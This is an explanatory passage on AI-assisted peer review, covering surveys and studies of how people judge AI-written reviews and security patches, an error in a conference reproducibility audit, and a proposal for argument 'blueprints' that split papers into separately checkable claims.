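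People's preferences are a poor guide to whether a review is right. The AI conference AAAI provided AI reviews for its 2026 submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses, in which people rated the AI reviews above human reviews on several points, including technical accuracy. Such a survey can't distinguish accurate reviews from ones that only sound accurate.

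Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 students and professionals to choose between pairs of security fixes. Participants valued clear explanations as well as correctness. AI had written both fixes in each pair, but after participants chose, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one. Some switched to that fix, but most ignored the information.

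People have also missed mistakes in critiques they were responsible for. According to *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), organisers of a project to reproduce papers from the ICML 2026 conference had to withdraw a claim that one paper's result was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

A reviewer can make such mistakes easier to catch by giving people evidence they can test, like an input that makes a program fail. This guards against false alarms but not faults the reviewer never mentions.

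### Breaking results into separate claims

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, proposes that authors submit a diagram of their argument, called a *blueprint*, alongside the paper. A paper presents its argument as continuous text, so every reviewer has to work out which evidence supports which claim. In a blueprint, claims, evidence and assumptions are separate boxes, and labelled links show which ones support or contradict others.

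A reviewer can then check one claim and its evidence without reconstructing the whole argument. Different people or AI systems can check different parts and attach objections to the exact claims they doubt. Software also flags structural problems, such as a claim marked as supported with nothing supporting it.

The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to divide long proofs into small steps for Lean to check. In most other fields, a person still has to judge whether the evidence supports a claim.

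Ma has built a working prototype that people and AI agents can edit together, but hasn't yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers time or help them find more errors. Authors need extra time to prepare a blueprint. If preparing it takes ten hours and saves each reviewer two, the total time spent falls only when more than five people review the work.

An author can also hide the hardest step inside one vague box, and an AI can produce a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper. Ma replies that explicit links at least give reviewers something definite to challenge. Blueprints might also expose some omissions like those in Litvak's test, since a claim with no evidence attached would be easy to spot, but they would not show an assumption that the author never wrote down.
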